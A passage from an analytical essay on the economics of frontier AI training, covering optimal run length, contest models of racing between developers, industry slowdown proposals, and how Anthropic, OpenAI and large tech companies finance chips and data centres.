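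Epoch AI's later estimates of 1.35-fold and threefold progress a year give a g of about 1.4 and a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At those rates, a developer with two years until its deadline would get more than twice as much effective computation by waiting 15 months and then training for less than nine as it would by starting immediately and training for the full two years. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, if that continues, would reach the limit around 2027. After that, developers would need more chips to keep making runs larger.

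The limit also restricts how much of a cluster's value one run can use up. If a cluster loses its value evenly over four years, an 8.6-month run uses up about 18% of it, or $9 billion for a $50 billion cluster.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, tested the 2022 model on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which is within all but the strictest limits. But developers didn't seem to choose their schedules the way the model assumes. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old, and longer runs didn't use less efficient chips. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. The model also treats chips as worthless after the run, although their owner can keep using them or rent them out.

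In a reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold. That seems reasonable, since the pressure to release sooner would make runs shorter than the model predicts.

### If human-level AI requires one large jump

Small training runs are a poor guide if human-level ability appears only above a certain size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once a model's error falls below a threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) likewise distinguishes measured performance, which improves continuously, from practical abilities, which may appear abruptly. The error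 of a company's models could fall exactly as predicted, with no sign of human-level AI until the company paid for the run that crossed the threshold.

In that case, a developer would learn little from a series of smaller runs, but waiting would become more attractive. If only an $80 billion run could work, it would cost about $20 billion after one year and $5 billion after two. Waiting the first year would save $60 billion, more than the $33 billion lost in expected profit.

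The record so far gives some reason to doubt that there will be one large jump. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that once a task starts to improve substantially with scale, it usually continues to improve predictably. Human-level AI would also have to do thousands of different tasks, and even if each had its own threshold, a developer would probably see models master some long before the rest. This evidence is weaker for the last few tasks, which may be worth the most and may not have started to improve yet.

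The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a different kind of jump, in which a new method would make forecasts based on computation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this hasn't happened. The move to models that reason at length sped up progress around 2024, but according to the post, not by enough to count as the jump Yudkowsky expected.

### Other uses for the money

Another billion dollars may be better spent on improving training methods than on a larger final run. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation to train a model on text as to train it later on tasks with graded answers. New methods for the later stage then made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the text training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to train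 on text and $2 million to train on tasks. With the new methods, the same performance would cost $20 million for text and $2 million for tasks.

OpenAI still needed experiments to make these methods work, and its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its main model's final training run became smaller. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected later models to need larger training runs again, because spending on the new stage couldn't keep growing so quickly for much more than a year.

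Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a developer could earn money by serving customers with the chips it reserves for a training run.

A developer can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to use, by training a smaller model on more data. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what it takes to train on one. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore have to produce 60 trillion tokens for customers before serving them took as much computation as training. Epoch AI expects training and serving to use roughly equal computation over a typical model's lifetime. The extra spending on training makes sense if the developer expects much heavier use than that.

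Running costs would matter even more for human-level AI. The company in the worked example spends $750 billion a year. If all of that is for running the model, making it 10% cheaper to run would add $75 billion a year to profit and about $129 billion to the prize. With a 10% chance of success, the company could pay up to $13 billion for that improvement, even if the improvement didn't make success more likely.

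## How rivals change what it is rational to spend

Competition makes winning less profitable and losing more expensive. In the worked example, if rivals catch up after six months instead of three years, the prize falls from $863 billion to $164 billion, and the most the company should pay for the training run falls from $86 billion to $16 billion.

But suppose the company also has an older business worth $300 billion, which a rival's AI would destroy but its own AI would leave intact. If the training run raises the company's chance of success by 10 percentage points and lowers the rival's by the same amount, it also saves an expected $30 billion of the older business. The most the company would rationally pay for the run then rises to $46 billion.

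### A contest with one winner

Economists use the word contest for a competition in which every entrant pays its costs but only the winner gets the prize. In the simplest version, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A company that spends x against rivals who together spend S can expect to gain

x ÷ (x + S) × prize − x

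It should keep spending until another dollar raises the first term by exactly one dollar. If n equally capable companies all do this, each ends up spending

(n − 1) ÷ n² × prize

and none of them can do better by changing its own spending alone. With the $863 billion prize, the results are as follows.

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $216 billion | $432 billion | $216 billion |
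| 4 | $162 billion | $647 billion | $54 billion |
| 10 | $78 billion | $777 billion | $9 billion |

If two companies each spend $216 billion, an extra $10 billion would raise one company's chance of winning from 50% to 51.1%. That increase is worth only $9.8 billion, so neither company has a reason to spend more. As more rivals enter, each company spends less, but total spending rises.

When two or four companies compete, each spends far more than the $86 billion limit in the worked example because, in the model, somebody is certain to win. If the chance that anyone will produce human-level AI is only 10%, regardless of how much the companies spend, every dollar amount in the table falls by 90%. Two companies would then spend about $22 billion each, and four would spend about $16 billion each.

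The result also depends on how strongly spending affects who wins. Tullock's formula can account for this by raising each company's spending to a power before calculating the shares. A higher power gives the bigger spender a larger advantage. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that spending rises in proportion to the power, for powers up to 1. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a power of 2 is enough to make any number of rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Four rivals do so at a power of 1.33.

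| Power | Odds of beating a rival with half the money | Total spending, two companies | Total spending, four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | $216 billion | $324 billion |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | $432 billion | $647 billion |
| 1.33 | 2.5 to 1 | $575 billion | $863 billion |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | $863 billion | $863 billion |

Nobody has measured this power for AI. OpenAI was apparently disappointed with GPT-4.5 despite its large training run, which suggests that the bigger spender doesn't always win.

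In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the biggest spender is certain to win, even if it spends only a dollar more than the next company. A rival that knew how much a company would spend could beat it by a dollar, so each company does best to be unpredictable. With two companies, each is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing to the full $863 billion prize, or $432 billion on average. Together they spend the whole prize on average, so neither expects to gain anything.

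*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* distinguishes this average from what companies spend in any particular contest. In the two-company auction, total spending has a 50% chance of exceeding the prize. An industry could therefore lose hundreds of billions of dollars on a race even if every company calculated correctly.

People in experiments tend to spend more than the models predict. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports that participants overspent by a median of 72% across 30 experiments. If four AI companies overspent by the same proportion under the simplest Tullock model, each would spend $278 billion for a one-in-four chance at $863 billion, and would lose $62 billion on average. Some participants seemed to want to win for its own sake, since more than 40% of those in one experiment spent money trying to win a prize of zero.

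Mistakes also caused some of the overspending. When the model predicted spending of 22.5, participants who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those limited to 40 spent 21.0. A budget limit can evidently prevent some overspending even when it is well above the rational amount. These experiments used small sums, and a company's board has more time and better advice than a laboratory participant. But the founders of AI companies may well care about winning for its own sake.

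### Many rounds and several sellers

AI development differs from both models in ways that affect how much it is rational to spend. The models have one round and one winner, and the losers get nothing back. AI companies release several AI models a year and can see how their rivals are doing before they pay for the next training run. After a failure, they can use their chips for something else. Several companies can also make a profit selling AI models at the same time.

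Corchón points out that a company's "chance of winning" can also stand for its share of the prize, so the same formula applies to companies that divide a market in proportion to their spending. But this assumes that the market is worth the same however many companies share it. If price competition between four sellers cut their combined profit from $863 billion to $300 billion, each would spend $56 billion instead of $162 billion.

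The effect of having many rounds depends on how long a lead lasts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses contests made up of a series of battles, with one prize at the end. In a tug-of-war, where a company wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, a company that falls behind early is discouraged and spends less, so the leader can spend less too. Total spending stays below the value of the prize even if the contest can go on forever.

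Rivals' combined spending approaches the value of the whole prize if the lead keeps switching between them. Deng and colleagues model an established company and a challenger in a market where new technology or changing tastes can reopen the competition. Both keep spending because the challenger always has some chance of overtaking the leader. Their general rule is that the two companies will together spend more than 96% of the prize, or about $828 billion in the example, if there is a 99% chance that each will at some point be so far behind that its prospects are worth no more than 1% of the prize.

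So far, AI looks more like the second case, since the leading companies have repeatedly overtaken one another within months. If AI begins to speed up its owner's research, a lead could last much longer and rivals might give up. Total spending would then be lower, but the race for that first lasting lead could be very expensive. Revenue also keeps companies in the race, because a trailing developer can still earn money from its current model. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which prizes for individual battles kept competitors in the contest.

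### Companies with something to lose

Google and Microsoft entered the race with very profitable businesses. Economists have long disagreed about whether such a company should spend more or less on a new technology than a newcomer. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less to gain because the new product partly replaces its old one. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist will pay more than a newcomer would, to keep the newcomer out.

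A hypothetical search company is worth $400 billion. Adding an AI assistant would raise its value to $600 billion if nobody else had one. If a newcomer launched the assistant first, competition would leave the search company worth $150 billion and the newcomer worth $250 billion.

If no newcomer is likely to appear, the search company gains only $200 billion from the assistant, less than the $250 billion a newcomer would gain. This is Arrow's case. But if a newcomer is certain to launch the assistant unless the search company does so first, the search company's choice is between $600 billion and $150 billion. It should then be willing to pay up to $450 billion to be first. Gilbert and Newbery's result follows because the two companies together earn less as competitors than one would earn alone. For any chance of a newcomer in between,

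search company's gain = $200 billion + $250 billion × chance that a newcomer launches

In this example, the search company has more to gain than the newcomer once that chance exceeds 20%.

Google's history roughly fits. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had built a capable chatbot called LaMDA but had not released it widely. It announced a public chatbot less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. Google may have waited because it feared a chatbot would replace its search advertising, but it may also have been protecting its reputation, since chatbots at the time often stated falsehoods.

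Microsoft faces a similar problem because it sells much of its office software per user, and AI that did office work would reduce the number of people who need a licence. Microsoft has limited this risk by owning about 27% of OpenAI, so it would share in the profits if OpenAI's products took customers from Microsoft's.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument is weaker for human-level AI than for an improved search engine. If the new product made the old one worthless, a newcomer would get the full $600 billion and the search company nothing. The search company would gain the same $600 billion by being first only if a newcomer were otherwise certain to succeed, and it would gain less if the newcomer might fail. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that an established company invests less than a challenger when success is uncertain and the invention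 is radical enough.

Executives at Google and Meta have described underinvestment as the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow.

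These statements suggest that both men believed rivals were likely to succeed, but they were also explaining enormous bills to shareholders, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the danger of spending less. Pichai added that Google could find other uses for any surplus data centres, which lowers the cost of overspending whether or not Google has rivals. Neither of them said how large the two risks were, though their size limits how much extra spending is rational. If losing the race would cost a company $500 billion, a training run that reduces the chance of losing by one percentage point gains $5 billion in value from that reduction.

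### Letting someone else go first

A company can also let a rival take the risk. Suppose a leader pays $10 billion for a 10% chance of producing human-level AI, while a follower pays the same amount only if the leader succeeds. The follower's expected cost is $1 billion, so the leader pays $9 billion more on average for a 10% chance of earning extra profit until the follower catches up. In the worked example, each year of that profit is worth up to $329 billion today. Leading is therefore better if the lead lasts more than about three months, or about seven months if the chance of success is 5%.

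A follower that begins training only after the leader succeeds will usually be behind by at least the length of one training run, which is a little over three months for a 100-day run. Distillation or an open-weight copy could shorten the gap, and the follower's run would probably cost less than $10 billion because methods improve. But if every company waits, the first to start can expect a longer lead, which makes leading attractive again.

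Mustafa Suleyman, who leads development of Microsoft's own AI models, defended a version of this strategy in April 2025. He told CNBC that Microsoft aimed to be a close second because it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the frontier. But Microsoft could already sell OpenAI's latest models, and its contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on human-level AI. After a new agreement removed the restriction in October 2025, Microsoft set up a team to develop such systems. The contract may therefore have been part of the reason for Suleyman's strategy.

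### Slowing down alone or together

In a contest, companies would all be better off if they could agree to spend less. The table shows one company's expected gain when two companies compete for the $863 billion prize under the simplest Tullock model and each spends either the usual $216 billion or half that.

| | Rival spends $216 billion | Rival spends $108 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $216 billion | $216 billion | $360 billion |
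| Company spends $108 billion | $180 billion | $324 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains more by spending the full amount. But if both cut their spending, each would gain $108 billion, because each would still have an even chance of winning. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

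In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They were concerned about safety rather than wasted money, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind whether it does so for safety or to save money.

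Anthropic then slowed part of its work without an agreement. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main text-training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its parameters. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

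Amodei considered a six-week delay in pretraining very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects a much smaller effect on the technology. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

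The two estimates imply very different costs for Anthropic. In the worked example, a company's expected loss would be about $3.8 billion if it lost six weeks of its lead, but about $0.3 billion if it lost three days. Six weeks of progress in chips and algorithms would also reduce the cost of a $3 billion run by about 15%, or $0.45 billion, so the three-day setback could save money overall. But Lifland's estimate is for when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's next product could be delayed by much longer. Since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, it could lose sales from a late product well before anyone builds human-level AI.

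Investors didn't seem alarmed when Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Amodei also proposed new legislation in the essay.

That waiting period could matter more than the delay if Anthropic keeps it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it as AI took over more research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning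 AI far more capable than people, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished training other models and needed its chips for their later training stages anyway. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why a company worried about safety might slow down a little but refuse to stop. If the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it develops it and a 60% chance if a rival does, stopping alone makes the world less safe. But a rival could make the same calculation in its own favor, and then neither would stop.

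An agreement would avoid this problem, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic and the other three companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, and that this reduces the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

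The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. A central question will probably be whether the executives made an agreement. American law allows rivals to independently do the same thing, and public posts supporting an idea are weaker evidence of a deal than a private promise would be. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

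Even a lawful agreement would work only if companies could check that the others were keeping to it. Otherwise, as the payoff table shows, a company could gain $36 billion by secretly returning to full spending while its rival kept its promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down. Until such a system exists, a company has little reason to assume that its rivals will limit their spending.

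### When speed comes at the expense of safety

Rivals can also affect what a company buys with its money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams differ in ability, and each decides how much effort to put into safety. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

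ability − safety

Safety is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how able the others are, the leading team chooses

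safety = lead in ability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%, because the team in second place is less willing to cut corners in order to win.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two tend to be closer in ability. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 80% with four. Information also makes the race more dangerous. When two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the risk is 50%. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut safety by exactly the amount needed to win. AI companies publish test results whenever they release a model, so they are closer to the more dangerous case, where teams know each other's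 abilities.

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model treats safety only as a handicap, but customers may prefer a safer product. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", but he also thinks companies can compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, and the method works only for practices that job candidates or customers can see. A company could still cut internal testing without outsiders noticing.

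A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), found that the danger depends on how long the race is. It modelled developers who can either follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster. Those who skip them risk a setback, and others may catch and punish them. When a developer can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, and society may need regulation to stop them. But private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of speed and risk. When victory is far off, society would sometimes benefit if developers took more risks, so strict rules could do harm. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, the results for a short race are the relevant ones.

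## Company cash, venture funding and debt

A company can spend only what it has or can raise, even if a race makes it want to spend more. It should therefore spend the amount that maximizes its expected profit, or all the money it can get if that is less. In the earlier example of a training run with an $863 billion prize, the best amount to spend was $37 billion. A company that could raise only $30 billion would have to stop there, although one more dollar would add about $1.25 to its expected prize. If the company had $60 billion in the bank, it should still spend only $37 billion.

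Outsiders can get some idea of whether a company's spending is limited by a lack of money or a lack of profitable projects from the financing terms it accepts. A company short of money will borrow at high interest or sell shares cheaply, because it expects each extra dollar it spends to return more than a dollar. One that turns down cheap loans has probably run out of projects it expects to be profitable.

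### How much money there is

Any of the main sources of money could pay for a $3 billion training run, which is near the top of the range for 2026, but a new cluster is much harder to pay for. Investors worldwide put $698 billion into start-ups from January to September, according to *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI closed a $122 billion private funding round in March, the largest until then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, when it first sold shares to the public, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

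The table compares these sums with the $3 billion run and the $50 billion cluster from the earlier examples, and with the $200 billion of hardware needed for the largest training run Epoch AI considers feasible in 2030.

| Source of money | Amount | $3 billion run | $50 billion cluster | $200 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global venture funding, January to September 2026 | $698 billion | 0.4% | 7% | 29% |
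| OpenAI's private round | $122 billion | 2.5% | 41% | 164% |
| Anthropic's public share sale | $81 billion | 4% | 62% | 246% |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2026 plans | $730 billion | 0.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Four companies' free cash flow, latest 12 months | $62 billion | 5% | 80% | 321% |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure. It is the right figure to compare with the cost of a cluster if the company wants to build the cluster on top of everything else it has planned. A company that cared enough about human-level AI could instead cancel other projects to free its whole capital budget.

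Most start-ups find it harder to raise money than the venture total suggests. AI companies received 82.7% of the money in American deals, and the number of deals fell by 23%. The pace of funding has also slowed. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) implies an average of $255 billion a quarter up to June. The accounting firm KPMG's count for the third quarter, cited in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), is a third lower, though different counting methods may explain part of the gap.

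Much of this money comes from other companies rather than venture funds. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion in funding. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing and chips, so they can expect to get some of their investment back as sales.

### The four largest spenders

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can build a cluster without venture funding, but their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. The Chinese business journalist 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that three of the four spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

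| | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital expenditure, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies define these figures slightly differently, but together they were about $26 billion short in a single quarter. Fitzgerald expects their capital expenditure to reach about $1 trillion in 2027. The credit-rating agency S&P expects these four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

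A profitable company can cover such a gap by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the quarter and still sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already mentioned Alphabet's plans to raise $80 billion for AI. Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan."

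Shareholders may object to the spending before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after it published its third-quarter results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. The bad news included capital expenditure, but also lower advertising revenue than expected and a $5.2 billion European fine that reduced the quarter's cash flow. But investors reacted better to the results of Microsoft, the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow that quarter.

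### How a venture investor decides

A venture investor buys shares in young companies and expects to lose money on most of them. Correlation Ventures, an American investment firm, looked at about 21,600 venture financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that 65% returned less than the investors had put in. Only 4% returned ten times the investment or more. Because those few have to make up for all the others, an investor asks how much a company would be worth if everything went well, and compares the answer with

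required multiple = (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ chance of success

In the worked example, a successful developer earns a total profit of $1.5 trillion, on average four years after committing its money. An investor who wants 15% a year and sees a 10% chance of success needs to get back 17.5 times the investment if the project succeeds. For a $1 billion run, that is $17.5 billion, or a little over 1% of the profit, leaving the rest for the founders, staff and other investors. For a $100 billion run, it is $1.75 trillion, which is more than the investor would get even by owning the whole company.

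The $86 billion limit in the worked example assumes that investors require a return of 15% a year. Venture investors often want more because their money is locked up for a long time. At 25%, the required multiple is 24 and the largest training run worth funding costs about $61 billion.

Fund size also limits how much a venture fund can invest in one company. Funds commonly avoid putting more than about a tenth of their money into a single company, so a $1 billion investment requires a fund of about $10 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, raised about $15 billion across several funds in January 2026. A $100 billion investment would require a fund of about $1 trillion, which is more than all the world's venture investors spent in the first nine months of 2026. SoftBank's Vision Fund, which was exceptionally large when it launched in 2017, had close to $100 billion,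 so an investment of that size would have taken all its money.

An investor with $20 billion can fund twenty $1 billion training runs. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Putting the full $20 billion into a single run with the same odds carries a 90% chance of losing it all. Spreading the money helps less than these figures suggest because different developers use similar methods, so their runs could easily fail together.

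Developers that outgrow venture funds therefore turn to suppliers, the stock market and lenders. Anthropic has used all three.

### Anthropic's borrowed chips

Ordinary lenders can't finance a training run that is likely to fail and leave nothing of value. If such a run has a 10% chance of success, a lender who wants to earn 5% on average has to charge 950% interest. But chips and buildings keep some value after a failed run, so lenders can finance the cluster, while the developer has to find the money to rent it.

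In an August 2026 study of whether a shortage of finance would slow the growth of AI computing, Epoch AI traced how Anthropic financed AI chips. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. It could not have paid for the chips itself, so investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

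| Loan | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom back it? | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Broadcom supplies the chip systems, so it profits when the deal goes ahead. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Either way, it must then pay what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the chips they could claim.

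The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that can supply 1.43 gigawatts of power to computing equipment. Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the interest rate on the debt is 7.75% despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise.

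If Anthropic had to repay the full $34.5 billion for the chips in equal instalments over five years at 6% interest, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That is almost as much as its annualised revenue when it announced the plan. By the end of October 2026, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, and the same payments would take about a tenth of it.

### What the lenders were betting on

The B loan is the best evidence of how risky lenders thought Anthropic was, because nobody else guarantees it. It pays 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 loan. If a default would cost the B lenders everything and the A2 lenders nothing, a 2.5% chance of default each year would explain the difference, since 1.085 × 0.975 ≈ 1.058. If the B lenders expected to recover half their money, the chance could be about 5%. Lenders also charge extra for bearing risk, so their real estimate would be lower.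 All of these figures are far below the 90% chance of failure in the worked example.

The lenders could accept such low interest because being repaid didn't depend on Anthropic building human-level AI. The A2 lenders get 5.75% whether Anthropic builds it or just continues to sell coding tools, so even a lender who thought human-level AI was impossible could sensibly have taken part. Their risk depends on whether Anthropic can pay rent for five years, how much used chips will sell for, and whether Broadcom will keep its promise.

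Shareholders gain if Anthropic becomes far more valuable, but investors could justify even the share price without expecting human-level AI. The $1.5 trillion valuation in November was about 19 times annualised revenue. If revenue tripled and 30% of it were profit, that valuation would be about 21 times yearly profit, which is not unusual for a large technology company.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, and the speed of the Anthropic deals supports this for clusters of around $50 billion. The conclusion is harder to extend to much larger sums. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would take roughly $700 billion of loans, of which Broadcom would guarantee about $600 billion if it backed the same proportion as before.

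A guarantee is also less reliable when the guarantor depends on the same demand as the borrower. If demand for AI fell sharply enough for Anthropic to default, Broadcom would have to pay Anthropic's lenders while selling fewer chips. Google would face the same problem with the data centres, on top of the $924 billion of future purchases it had already committed to by the end of September.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

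OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly, but it spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives more recent figures, but they leave out some expenses and so aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

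| | OpenAI, second quarter 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted cost per dollar of revenue | $2.50 | $2.09 | $0.85 |

OpenAI's losses shrank relative to its revenue but grew in dollars, so it needs more outside money each quarter. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company put off a public share sale until 2027 and was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with $11 billion already secured. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the company extended the round in early December. The full $20 billion target would cover about five and a half months of losses at the third-quarter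 rate.

The delay suggests that access to money has started to matter for OpenAI, which had raised six times as much in March. But investors may be objecting to the valuation. They might invest at $900 billion but not at $1.25 trillion, in which case OpenAI can still raise the money if its existing owners accept a smaller share.

Anthropic has more room to spend. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the increase in their value counted as a loss. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line but not the money from its public share sale.

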